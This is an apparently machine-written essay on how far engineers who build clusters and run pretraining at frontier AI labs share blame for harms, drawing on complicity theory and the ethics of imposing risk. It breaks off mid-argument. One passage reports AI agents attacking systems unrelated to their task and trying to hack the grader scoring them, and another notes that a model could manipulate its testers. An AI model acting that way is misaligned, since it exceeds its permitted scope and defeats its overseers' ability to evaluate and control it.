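# Moral responsibility of pretraining, scaling and compute-infrastructure engineers at frontier AI labs

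## What do pretraining, scaling and compute engineers do?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Inside each lab, some engineers build the computing clusters and run the large training jobs that produce the starting point for every later model. The question of their moral responsibility is how much blame they deserve if frontier training is wrong or the models later cause harm, compared with the executives who ordered the work, the colleagues who finished the models and the users who misused them. The answer depends partly on facts about the work, especially who decides what and when.

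A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting them. The model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software compares these probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward), then shapes its skills and behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

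### Four jobs

Pretraining researchers design the model and choose what it learns from. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists research on model architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimizers (the rules for changing the model's weights in response to its errors).

Scaling researchers study how a model improves as the lab puts more compute (computing power) into it. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, a 2026 Air Street Press interview, Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, described the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

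Training-systems engineers write the software that spreads one model across thousands of chips, and they keep the training run going. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes this work on the team that trains the company's production models. Team members trace faults ranging from broken chips to odd behaviour in the learning itself, and during launches they may have to respond on evenings and weekends.

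Cluster and data-centre engineers supply the machine: power, cooling, chips, network and storage.

People often work across these roles. Anthropic wants its training-systems engineers to enjoy research and engineering about equally, and the sample projects for its pretraining researchers include plans for surviving hardware faults. The teams can be small for what they produce. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, managed just over 40 people when 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed him in May 2024. Since then AI has taken over much of the programming. More than 80% of the code Anthropic merges now comes from its model, Claude, according to a company essay that Air Street Press raised with Moskovitz. He added that people in the labs no longer supervise every step.

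### Site, power and chips

A training run needs chips and a site with enough electricity to power them. Most of the chips are GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction of these sites through satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of the largest sites at tens of billions of dollars, and its *AI data centers* reports that they go from empty land to operation in under two years.

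Compute-infrastructure engineers often work for a different company from the engineers who train the model. Google and Meta mostly own their AI hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Someone who installs chips for Claude at New Carlisle, Indiana, may therefore be employed by Amazon. The labs still help design the hardware. OpenAI's Scaling team, for example, spent two years working with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA on a new way to connect the chips, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

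### Network and cluster software

The connections matter because a single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, and one late arrival can leave other chips idle. OpenAI split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight slower ones, each leading to a separate parallel network. A switch that could handle 64 fast connections can then handle 512 slower ones, so two layers of switches are enough to join about 131,000 GPUs. The usual design needs three or four layers, which means more parts that can fail. The system also spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and, within microseconds, stops using any path that loses data.

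The other constraint is the distance between GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that joins several buildings into one cluster. The delay between GPUs in different buildings is about 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta's engineers therefore keep GPUs that constantly exchange data in the same building, and let only less urgent traffic cross between buildings.

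Training-systems engineers then have to divide the model among chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes how this was done. The largest model has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each fill about 810 gigabytes, and each chip Meta used holds 80. The engineers divided the work in four ways at once. They split individual tables of weights between chips, gave different layers of the model to different chips, divided long texts into segments, and had separate groups of chips work on separate batches of data. A bad division leaves some chips idle until others finish. With careful tuning, Meta got 38 to 43% of the chips' theoretical speed.

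### Data

Pretraining researchers assemble the text that a model learns from. For Llama 3, Meta started with text from the web and removed adult content, sites with a lot of personal information, and sites ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. It deleted duplicate pages and lines, then used small classifier models to pick out the better writing. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

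Choosing these proportions means deciding what the model will be good at. The team chose them by experiment. It trained several small models on each mixture, used them to predict how a large model trained on the same mixture would perform, and then tested a candidate mixture on a larger model.

### Small runs that forecast a large one

A lab can afford very few runs at full size, so it learns what it can from cheap ones. What makes this possible is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. They measure a model's error as its loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve:

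L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and C₀ is a constant that researchers fit from small runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early statement of the idea, gives an exponent of about 0.054. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies, and nearly all those that fit a curve of this simple form find an exponent of about 0.05.

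Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of only 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Improvement is predictable but takes a lot of compute, which largely explains the size of the clusters. The simple formula omits the floor at which the loss must level off, since no model can predict text perfectly. OpenAI included a term for this floor when it forecast the loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, and it accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

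Meta used the method to decide how big Llama 3 should be. A fixed computing budget forces a trade-off between a larger model and more training text. The team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion weights on small budgets, found the best balance at each budget, and extended the trend to the full budget, about 3,800 times that of the largest experiment. The extended trend gave an optimum of 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, having also found that small departures from the optimum made little difference to performance at that size.

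Predicting a model's ability from its loss is less certain, however. Meta's team added a second curve that linked loss on a test's answers to the share of questions a model gets right. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

According to Moskovitz, scaling researchers' useful results go up to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. The researchers do not necessarily order the runs themselves.

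### The pretraining run

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 72 days and that the cluster needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling. Meta's account of the run shows what is involved in keeping a training run going.

In this kind of training, all the chips work in lockstep. Each processes its share of a batch, then they pool the results and update every weight before starting the next step. If one GPU fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Engineers have to choose how often to save, because a failure wastes hours of work if checkpoints are too far apart, but saving too often makes the chips spend their time writing to storage.

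Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 faulty GPUs and 72 GPU memory faults. Software bugs accounted for 54. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers had to make significant manual interventions only three times, because they had built software to detect a failure, replace the machine and restart the job.

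Some faults slow a training run without crashing it. A single slow chip can hold back thousands of others, so Meta's engineers wrote tools to find them. The engineers also had to manage the electricity supply, because when tens of thousands of chips pause or resume together, a site's power demand can change by tens of megawatts in an instant.

During the run, the researchers raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages, and cut back sources that had turned out to be poor. Near the end, they increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, in six stages.

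### Clusters in 2026

The machines have since grown well over tenfold. Epoch AI measures their computing power by the number of H100s that would match it, and five sites are at the top of its latest figures.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
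| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

By this measure, Colossus 2 has about 90 times the computing power of the chips that trained Llama 3 405B. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers total 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it also lists who uses each site.

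The power figures in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and warns that a whole site may not be used for one training run. A run can also need more compute than one site has. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained in remarks quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

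Larger clusters make the lockstep problem worse. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to 10. That can leave only 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. They instead divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The other groups keep training, and the stopped group copies their current weights when it rejoins. In measurements on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. The evidence that the method doesn't harm the finished model is thinner, as it comes from experiments on 256 GPUs.

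OpenAI addressed the same problem through the network. While it was training a recent frontier model, its operators restarted four major switches without having to coordinate with the teams whose jobs were running.

Engineers still have to trace the faults that automation cannot locate. In a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from chips that produced wrong or invalid numbers. Engineers traced all of them to seven machines, and an investigation could take several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

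### From base model to release

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Other teams then take over. Anthropic, for example, advertises separately for post-training engineers, who turn its base models into the versions of Claude that the public uses. Post-training now contributes more to the final model than it used to. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that better post-training helps explain why OpenAI could use less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5.

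Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. In each round, people chose the better of two answers, and Meta trained the model first on good examples and then on those preferences. Meta also added most of its safety measures at this stage, apart from filtering the original data. It tested the model on standard benchmarks, had people compare it with rival models, and assessed its safety separately. Training-systems engineers support this kind of work. Anthropic, for example, expects them to maintain the software that runs evaluations.

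Labs release models in different ways. Meta let anyone download the weights of the base and post-trained Llama 3 405B models, but held back versions that handle images, video and speech because they were still in development. Other labs keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access to the model. Neither of Anthropic's two advertisements for pretraining work lists deciding whether to release a model as a duty.

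### What a run leaves behind

The obvious product of these engineers' work is the model's weights. Thousands of chips run for months to produce a set of files that, for Llama 3 405B, would fit on one ordinary disk drive. Every later round of post-training can start from those files as long as a copy exists.

The cluster also remains, now tested and repaired, and can be used for a different model or by a different company. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

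Engineers also learn which settings keep training stable, which faults recur, and how to tell a bad chip from a bad batch of data. Some of this knowledge becomes public. Meta has published descriptions of its failures, and OpenAI released the specification of its network design for other companies to build on. Much of the rest is known only to the engineers who did the work. Anthropic asks its training-systems engineers to write down their debugging methods for colleagues, but also tells applicants that the knowledge they build up will compound "in ways that can't be easily transferred".

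## How does complicity theory measure a contribution to someone else's wrong?

If the engineers who build clusters and run training jobs share the blame for a fraud or attack that someone later commits with a model, they share it as helpers, because someone else commits the wrong and others usually decide whether to release the model. Philosophers call this complicity, which means contributing, actually or potentially, to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) gives one of the fullest accounts of how much blame a helper deserves.

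Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, take one of their main cases from aid work. More than two million people fled Rwanda during and after the 1994 genocide. The army that had committed the genocide took control of the refugee camps, diverted aid and used the civilians as a human shield. Aid organisations had to decide whether to stay, because feeding and treating the refugees also strengthened the killers.

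Lepora and Goodin ask four questions about such cases: whether the act contributed to the wrong at all, whether the person was responsible for contributing, how much blame the contribution deserves, and whether the act was still the best thing to do. The blame is pro tanto, meaning that it is assessed before considering any justification for the act. In their view, providing medical care at the height of a cholera epidemic in the camps was both complicit and right.

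### Helpers, co-principals and bystanders

Lepora and Goodin call someone whose act is part of the wrong a co-principal, which is more than a helper. Joseph Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a bank robbery, where the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals just as much as the people holding the guns. Each co-principal is responsible for the whole wrong, as each partner in a business is liable for all its debts.

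At the other extreme, some people approve of or associate with a wrongdoer without affecting what the wrongdoer does. Lepora and Goodin's short summary of the book (2017) gives the example of pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past. Such conduct may be shabby, but it becomes complicity only once it can affect events. If a gang commits another robbery because it knows a witness will keep quiet, the witness has contributed.

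In the Rwandan camps, the army's leaders were the principals. The government of Zaire let them cross the border with heavy weapons, and Lepora and Goodin class it as a collaborator, a helper that goes along with the wrongdoer's plan. The aid organisations knowingly supplied things that kept the plan going but did not adopt it, so Lepora and Goodin put them in a residual category of plain complicity.

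Whether an AI engineer is a co-principal or only a contributor depends on which act is the wrong. An engineer who helped train a model that a customer later used for fraud merely contributed to the fraud, but might be a co-principal if training the model was itself the wrong.

### When a helper is responsible

Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for responsibility. The helper must have acted voluntarily, knowing that the act would contribute to someone else's action and that the other person's action was wrong. Ignorance is no excuse if the helper could and should have known, meaning that it was possible to find out and the matter deserved the time and effort.

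A helper can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. Lepora and Goodin imagine a wife who drugs her husband to sleep so that she can meet her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. He has no interest in the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He is still complicit in wronging the husband if she could not have got the drugs without him.

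Crossing the threshold means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the answer may be a good one. An engineer may believe that their lab is more careful than its competitors and that the work does more good than harm. On this theory, that belief may justify what the engineer does, but the engineer is still a contributor.

### The four factors

In Lepora and Goodin's account, if a helper is responsible, their blame depends on four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is, how much the helper contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

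Badness here describes the act, not the person who did it. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim's act is worse because he killed someone, but Sam deserves more of the blame because he acted freely and Jim acted under duress. A helper therefore cannot escape blame merely by showing that the person who did the harm had an excuse.

The same contribution can also deserve more or less blame depending on the wrong it serves. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells an essential part of an atomic bomb to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of an ocean, and the other drops one on thousands of civilians. Other things being equal, the sale to the second government is worse.

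The general formula does not say how to combine the four factors. Reagle's rendering of it does:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose the wrong has a badness of 10, and every other factor runs from 0 to 1. A fully responsible helper whose contribution is 0.2, and who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose, gets a score of 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 2. A helper who contributes twice as much but is only half as responsible gets the same score. Because these factors are multiplied, a low value for one reduces the effect of the others.

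If responsibility is zero, both halves of the equation are zero. Reagle's example is a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. The teller contributed to the robbery, perhaps decisively, but deserves no blame.

If shared purpose is zero, the first half of the formula still applies. The doctor who sold the prescription is to blame even though the affair means nothing to him. So an engineer cannot avoid blame just by saying that he never wanted anyone to misuse the model.

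The equation can give a positive number even when the contribution is zero, because a person may share a wrongdoer's purpose without helping. Such a person is hard to call complicit. Lepora and Goodin allow that an act with no possible effect on the wrong may be blameworthy in itself, but not as a contribution to the wrong, and Reagle also doesn't count people who contribute nothing as complicit. The number in this case is best read as blame for the person's attitude.

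If badness is zero, the first half is zero, and the second half should be too. Responsibility requires that the helper knew, or should have known, that the other person's act was wrong, and nobody can know that if the act wasn't wrong. If neither frontier training nor anything people do with the models were wrong, the engineers would not be complicit, however much they contributed.

The equation multiplies the helper's contribution by the badness of the wrong, but it doesn't do the same for shared purpose. In the example above, fully sharing the wrongdoer's purpose raises the helper's score from 2 to 3. If the wrong were a hundred times worse, the score for contributing would rise to 200, but sharing the purpose would still add only 1. Wanting a massacre should surely count for more than wanting a petty theft, so anyone who uses the equation would have to build that difference into the score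 for shared purpose.

Shared purpose also comes in degrees. A helper may have several reasons for an act, share only one of them with the wrongdoer, and have been willing to act on the others alone.

### How large is the contribution?

The extent of the contribution is the most complicated of the four factors. Reagle divides it into six parts: centrality (which includes essentiality), proximity, reversibility, timing, planning role and responsiveness.

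Essentiality concerns whether the wrong could have happened without the act. An act is definitely essential if it is part of the wrong itself, or if the wrong could not happen in any way without it. In the Rwandan case, Lepora and Goodin say the decision to set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians was definitely essential. If the camps had excluded the soldiers, as international law requires, the army could not have used them as a shield.

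An act is potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some possible course of events but not in all. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a back-up assassin, who matters only if the first assassin's gun jams. They reason similarly that food and water for the camps were potentially essential to the abuse only if the army diverted some of this aid for war and if, in some scenario, it could not have succeeded without the diverted supplies.

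The back-up assassin's role remains potentially essential even if the first assassin's shot kills the target. Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the person could and should have expected at the time, because morality "is supposed to tell us, ahead of time, what we should do", and someone deciding whether to take a job doesn't yet know the result. The back-up assassin therefore gets no credit for turning out not to be needed, and a helper does not become guilty because of a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. People can also assess an engineer's complicity in a future catastrophe without waiting to see whether it happens.

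Centrality turns potential essentiality into a matter of degree. List all the ways in which the wrong might happen, with the probability of each, and mark the ones in which the act is necessary. Then:

centrality = (total probability of the marked ways) / (total probability of all the ways)

Suppose the first assassin has a 90% chance of killing the target, and the back-up is certain to succeed if he fails. Her shot is necessary only in the 10% of cases where he fails, so her centrality is 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.1. If his chance were only 50%, her centrality would be 0.5, even though she would have done nothing differently. A person's centrality depends partly on how likely others are to bring about the same result without them, so it matters whether a lab could easily replace an engineer.

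The ratio leaves out how likely the wrong is to occur. If a plot cannot proceed without a certain act, the centrality of that act is 1 whether the plot has an even chance of success or one in a million. The overall probability has to enter the assessment somewhere else, perhaps through an estimate of the expected harm. This omission is serious in a field where people disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Lepora and Goodin also say that centrality depends on the magnitude of the contribution, which the ratio doesn't measure either.

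It also gives strange results when many people do the same thing. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets strike the victim's heart at the same moment. No single shot made the difference, but each was potentially essential, because the other three guns might have jammed. But if each gun has a 1% chance of jamming, the chance that the other three all jam is one in a million. By the ratio alone, each marksman contributed almost nothing to the killing.

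Lepora and Goodin's discussion of the 1945 bombing of Dresden suggests an answer. In an ordinary air raid, each pilot's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. But hundreds of aircraft attacked Dresden, and together they started a firestorm that might well have been as deadly with one aircraft fewer. Lepora and Goodin reply that the pilots' acts together constituted the firebombing, which was the wrong, as well as causing the firestorm. If the same is true of the marksmen, each of them is a co-principal and his tiny centrality does not excuse him. The responsibility of people in any large team therefore depends heavily on whether they help with a wrong or jointly commit one.

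Proximity concerns how much still has to happen after the contribution for the wrong to occur. Lepora and Goodin count the later "chance and choice nodes", the points at which luck or someone's decision could still prevent the wrong. The more nodes there are, the less certain the contribution is to lead to the wrong, and the less responsible the contributor is. If four independent events must still occur, each with an even chance, the wrong follows only one time in sixteen. The person who fires a rifle has therefore usually made a closer contribution than the person who obtained it.

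A distant act can matter more if it is irreversible, because an early step may leave few real opportunities to stop the later ones. In the Rwandan camps, for example, everyone who entered automatically received refugee status, and officials could not then revoke it or send the person home. Once soldiers had settled among the civilians, separating them was also practically impossible. The decision to admit the soldiers came well before many of the later abuses, but those who made it had given up the easiest way to prevent those abuses.

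Timing matters because a person can contribute to further wrongdoing even after a wrong has taken place. If someone condones an act today and this encourages the wrongdoer to repeat it tomorrow, the approval has contributed to the next wrong.

The planning role separates people who help to make the plan from people who only follow it. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to formulate a plan to build a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit in the production of weapons of mass destruction because both knowingly contribute, and complicity does not require sharing the purpose. If their contributions are otherwise equal, the planner has more to answer for, because planning is an additional kind of contribution. But their contributions may not be otherwise equal, since someone who only follows a plan can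 still be essential to carrying it out.

Responsiveness is about how people follow a plan. Some adopt it as their own, track what everyone else is doing and adjust their work to make the plan succeed. Others do exactly what it requires, and may carry on even when they can see that this will defeat its larger purpose. Someone who solves unexpected problems to make the plan work contributes more than someone who only follows instructions.

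### Comparing different kinds of contribution

Lepora and Goodin do not say how to weigh these dimensions against each other. They say that a contribution is stronger if it is more central, more proximate or more irreversible, "other things being equal", but that other things rarely are equal and the dimensions may interact. Reagle's equation does not solve this problem, because it uses one number for the whole contribution without showing how to calculate it from the six parts.

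The theory can still rank two helpers if one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. It cannot rank an early contribution that is hard to undo against a late one that is easy to undo. Pretraining raises this difficulty because it comes long before most of the harm that people fear but produces model weights that can last indefinitely. Any claim that a pretraining engineer is, say, twice as much to blame as a colleague would depend on how much each dimension counts, which the theory does not specify.

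The framework may also count the same fact twice. Both centrality and proximity depend on what other people are likely to do, and an irreversible act matters largely because it leaves fewer later choices that could prevent the wrong. Hugo Slim, in a review of the book, called the framework "a bit clunky" but expected it to help people think through their predicament. That seems fair, since the framework is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for adding them up.

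The four factors leave out some morally important facts, such as whether a person has a special duty. Lepora and Goodin say that such a duty makes a person more to blame. Every strong swimmer on a crowded beach may be wrong to ignore a drowning person, but the lifeguard on duty is more to blame.

### Taking part without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases accountability on what he calls a participatory intention, rather than on making a difference. A participatory intention is an intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. If you bring the wine to a picnic and I bring the cheese, each of us acts for the sake of a picnic that neither of us provides alone.

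*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle in full. Under this principle, I am accountable for the wrong we do together "independently of the actual difference I make". The pilot of one bomber among hundreds is accountable for the destruction of the city because he joined in destroying it, whether or not his bombs would have made a difference if the other aircraft had not arrived.

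Kutz applies the principle to employees, such as an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but continuing to work for the company is enough to give him a participatory intention. Another example is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department to develop a technology with likely uses in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

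Kutz considers the engineer more involved than a clerk who ships the mines, but less accountable than the vice president in charge of selling them. The vice president is more accountable because he intends to direct the sale, while the engineer intends only to do his job.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating in a project and contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without participating in it. People can also contribute to a wrong from outside, as the doctor does when he sells the prescription, and Lepora and Goodin want to be able to blame them. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle part of the way toward such cases by arguing that knowing participation in a collective harm is enough for blame, even if it is unintentional.

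An employee is less of an outsider than the doctor, so on either theory a frontier engineer who knows what the lab is doing probably needs to justify their contribution. The theories differ when the engineer is easy to replace. If an equally good engineer would certainly have done the same work at the same time, none of the ways the wrong could happen requires the first engineer. On Lepora and Goodin's theory, the first engineer's contribution is then close to zero, unless they are a co-principal. Kutz would still hold them accountable.

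Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017) tests causal theories with a similar problem. A villain openly collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of criminals send small donations. The total is far more than the villain needs, so no single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Lepora and Goodin can reply that a donor who gives before knowing the total makes a potentially essential contribution. But that reply doesn't cover someone who donates knowing the villain already has enough. If that person is also complicit in the murder, making a difference cannot be the whole basis of complicity.

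Bazargan-Forward proposes that the donors are liable because they authorised the villain to act for them, and that such authority comes in degrees. This account fits donors, and perhaps investors, better than it fits employees, who usually carry out other people's instructions.

Pauer-Studer identifies a weakness in Kutz's theory, which relies on the claim that an employee like Miriam could not sincerely see herself as detached from the project. Some people can deceive themselves well enough to do so, and they should not escape blame for that reason. Pauer-Studer would instead check whether "I only do research" can accurately describe someone's job when the institution's aim is to produce weapons. She concludes that Miriam cannot claim to be simply a researcher, even if Miriam sincerely believes she is one.

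### Published criticisms

In a 2017 discussion of Lepora and Goodin's book in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Philippe Calain gave a largely favourable response. He called their strict definition of complicity perhaps controversial but convincing. It requires only a causal link to the wrong and knowledge of it.

Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepted that it can be right to contribute to a wrong if one can reasonably expect to lessen the victims' suffering. Lepora and Millum had argued in *The Tortured Patient* that a doctor should sometimes accept complicity in torture to treat the victim. Shue replied that this argument fails for the psychological methods used by the CIA, for three reasons. These methods aim to reduce prisoners to a compliant state, so a doctor cannot rely on what they say they want. The authorities would not let any one doctor get to know a prisoner. They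 also control the situation so completely that the doctor can do only what the torturers require.

In reply, Lepora and Goodin (2016) accepted that such victims might fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity, but denied that doctors should therefore turn them away. Refusing would abandon the victims and could even add to the torture, because a doctor who tells a prisoner that he is unfit to decide for himself reinforces what the torturers want him to believe.

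This answers Shue's point about consent better than his point about control. A helper who justifies complicity by the harm it prevents needs enough freedom to prevent some harm. Likewise, an engineer who joins a lab to make it safer needs a job that leaves room to act on that intention.

In their book, Lepora and Goodin define compromise by the conflict between an agent's own principles. Marks (2017), in *The ethics of compromise*, warned that this focus can lead people to neglect those who are affected by a compromise but have no part in making it. His example was a secret settlement with an oil or gas company that conceals a threat to public health.

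In *Complicity* (*Criminal Law and Philosophy*, 2016), French raises a more general worry. He questions the use of complicity to hold one person morally accountable for another's actions and their consequences, and sees difficulties in specifying both the act and the state of mind it requires. Judging helpers by what they could have expected beforehand partly addresses this worry, since it keeps them from being held responsible for every later event. But the verdict then depends heavily on what each helper knew and how much effort they should have made to find out more.

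## Is frontier training a wrong, and are its engineers helpers or authors?

An accusation of complicity has to name a principal wrong, the wrongful act that someone else helps with. Critics of frontier AI have at least three in mind:

- Wrong A: creating a dangerous model recklessly, which imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it.
- Wrong B: releasing or using a model in a way that causes a particular harm, such as a fraud or a cyberattack.
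- Wrong C: slow social harm to which many firms add and which no one intends, such as the gradual loss of jobs for beginners.

Wrongs A and B can come from different decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists starting a final large training run and deploying a model as separate high-stakes choices. A lab could train a model recklessly and never release it, or train one carefully and then sell access to people it had good reason to distrust.

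### The engineers' part in each wrong

Under wrong A, running the training job is part of the wrongful act, so the engineers who run it are co-principals even if executives ordered the run. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin allow that some co-principals have no say in the plan but adopt it, fit their own work around it and respond when it changes. A training-systems engineer who traces a fault to keep a run going fits that description well.

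Some people contribute to a training run without being part of it. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* distinguishes contributors from co-principals with two examples. A researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm, but consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By the same distinction, engineers who run a reckless training job are co-principals, while someone who connected the site's power supply before anyone had decided what to train there is a helper.

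The word "recklessly" is hard to apply at a frontier lab, where one team trains the model and another is responsible for the precautions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes recklessness as being aware of a risk and not taking adequate precautions, like someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes. A pretraining engineer is reckless to carry on if they know that the lab's precautions are poor, but not if they have good reason to trust those precautions, even if the lab's leaders know that they are poor.

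Training can also put people at risk, even though a set of weights does nothing until someone runs it, because labs have to run a model to test it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a model skilled at manipulation could influence the staff who are testing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. Someone still had to start those agents, so the training run was only part of the danger.

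Under wrong B, the engineers are helpers who contribute at an early stage. The wrongdoer is the executive who releases a model without proper safeguards, or the customer who uses it for fraud. The same engineer can still be a co-principal in wrong A. Similarly, in Reagle's example, someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery.

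Under wrong C, there may be no wrongdoer to help. Lepora and Goodin's principal wrong requires a plan. If fifty companies each sell a useful product, and employers then hire fewer beginners, nobody planned that result and each sale may have been innocent. Barrera, in *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, distinguishes helping with someone else's wrongdoing from adding to a collective harm. Lawson thinks knowing participation in a collective harm is enough for blame, so the engineers might still deserve some. But they would be responsible for their own small share of the harm, as a driver is for air pollution, and not for assisting anyone.

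### When imposing a risk is wrong

Wrong A depends on the idea that people can wrong others merely by putting them at risk, because the catastrophe that critics fear has not happened and may never happen.

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that the act is still plainly wrong. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander may use force to stop it, and the person who pulled the trigger could deserve severe punishment.

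Philosophers disagree about why imposing a risk is wrong. John Oberdiek argues that a risk reduces the victim's autonomy even if the victim is unaware of it, much as hidden traps limit where someone can walk. A reviewer on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, objects that a risk may leave a person with just as many choices as before and only make a bad outcome more likely. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, also rejects Oberdiek's account. She concludes that risk is itself harmful only in a narrow range of cases, so harm cannot explain in general why imposing risk is wrong.

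Alternatively, the stranger may have a right not to be put at risk. David McCarthy holds that everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, however small. Awkwardly, this implies that making toast infringes a neighbour's right, because it carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills them. The right could be limited to risks above some threshold, but Smith describes two cases that raise problems for this limit.

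In one example, the shooter picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. Each gun has six chambers, so the chance of death is one in 600,000. That is below a threshold of one in 500,000, yet the act still seems wrong.

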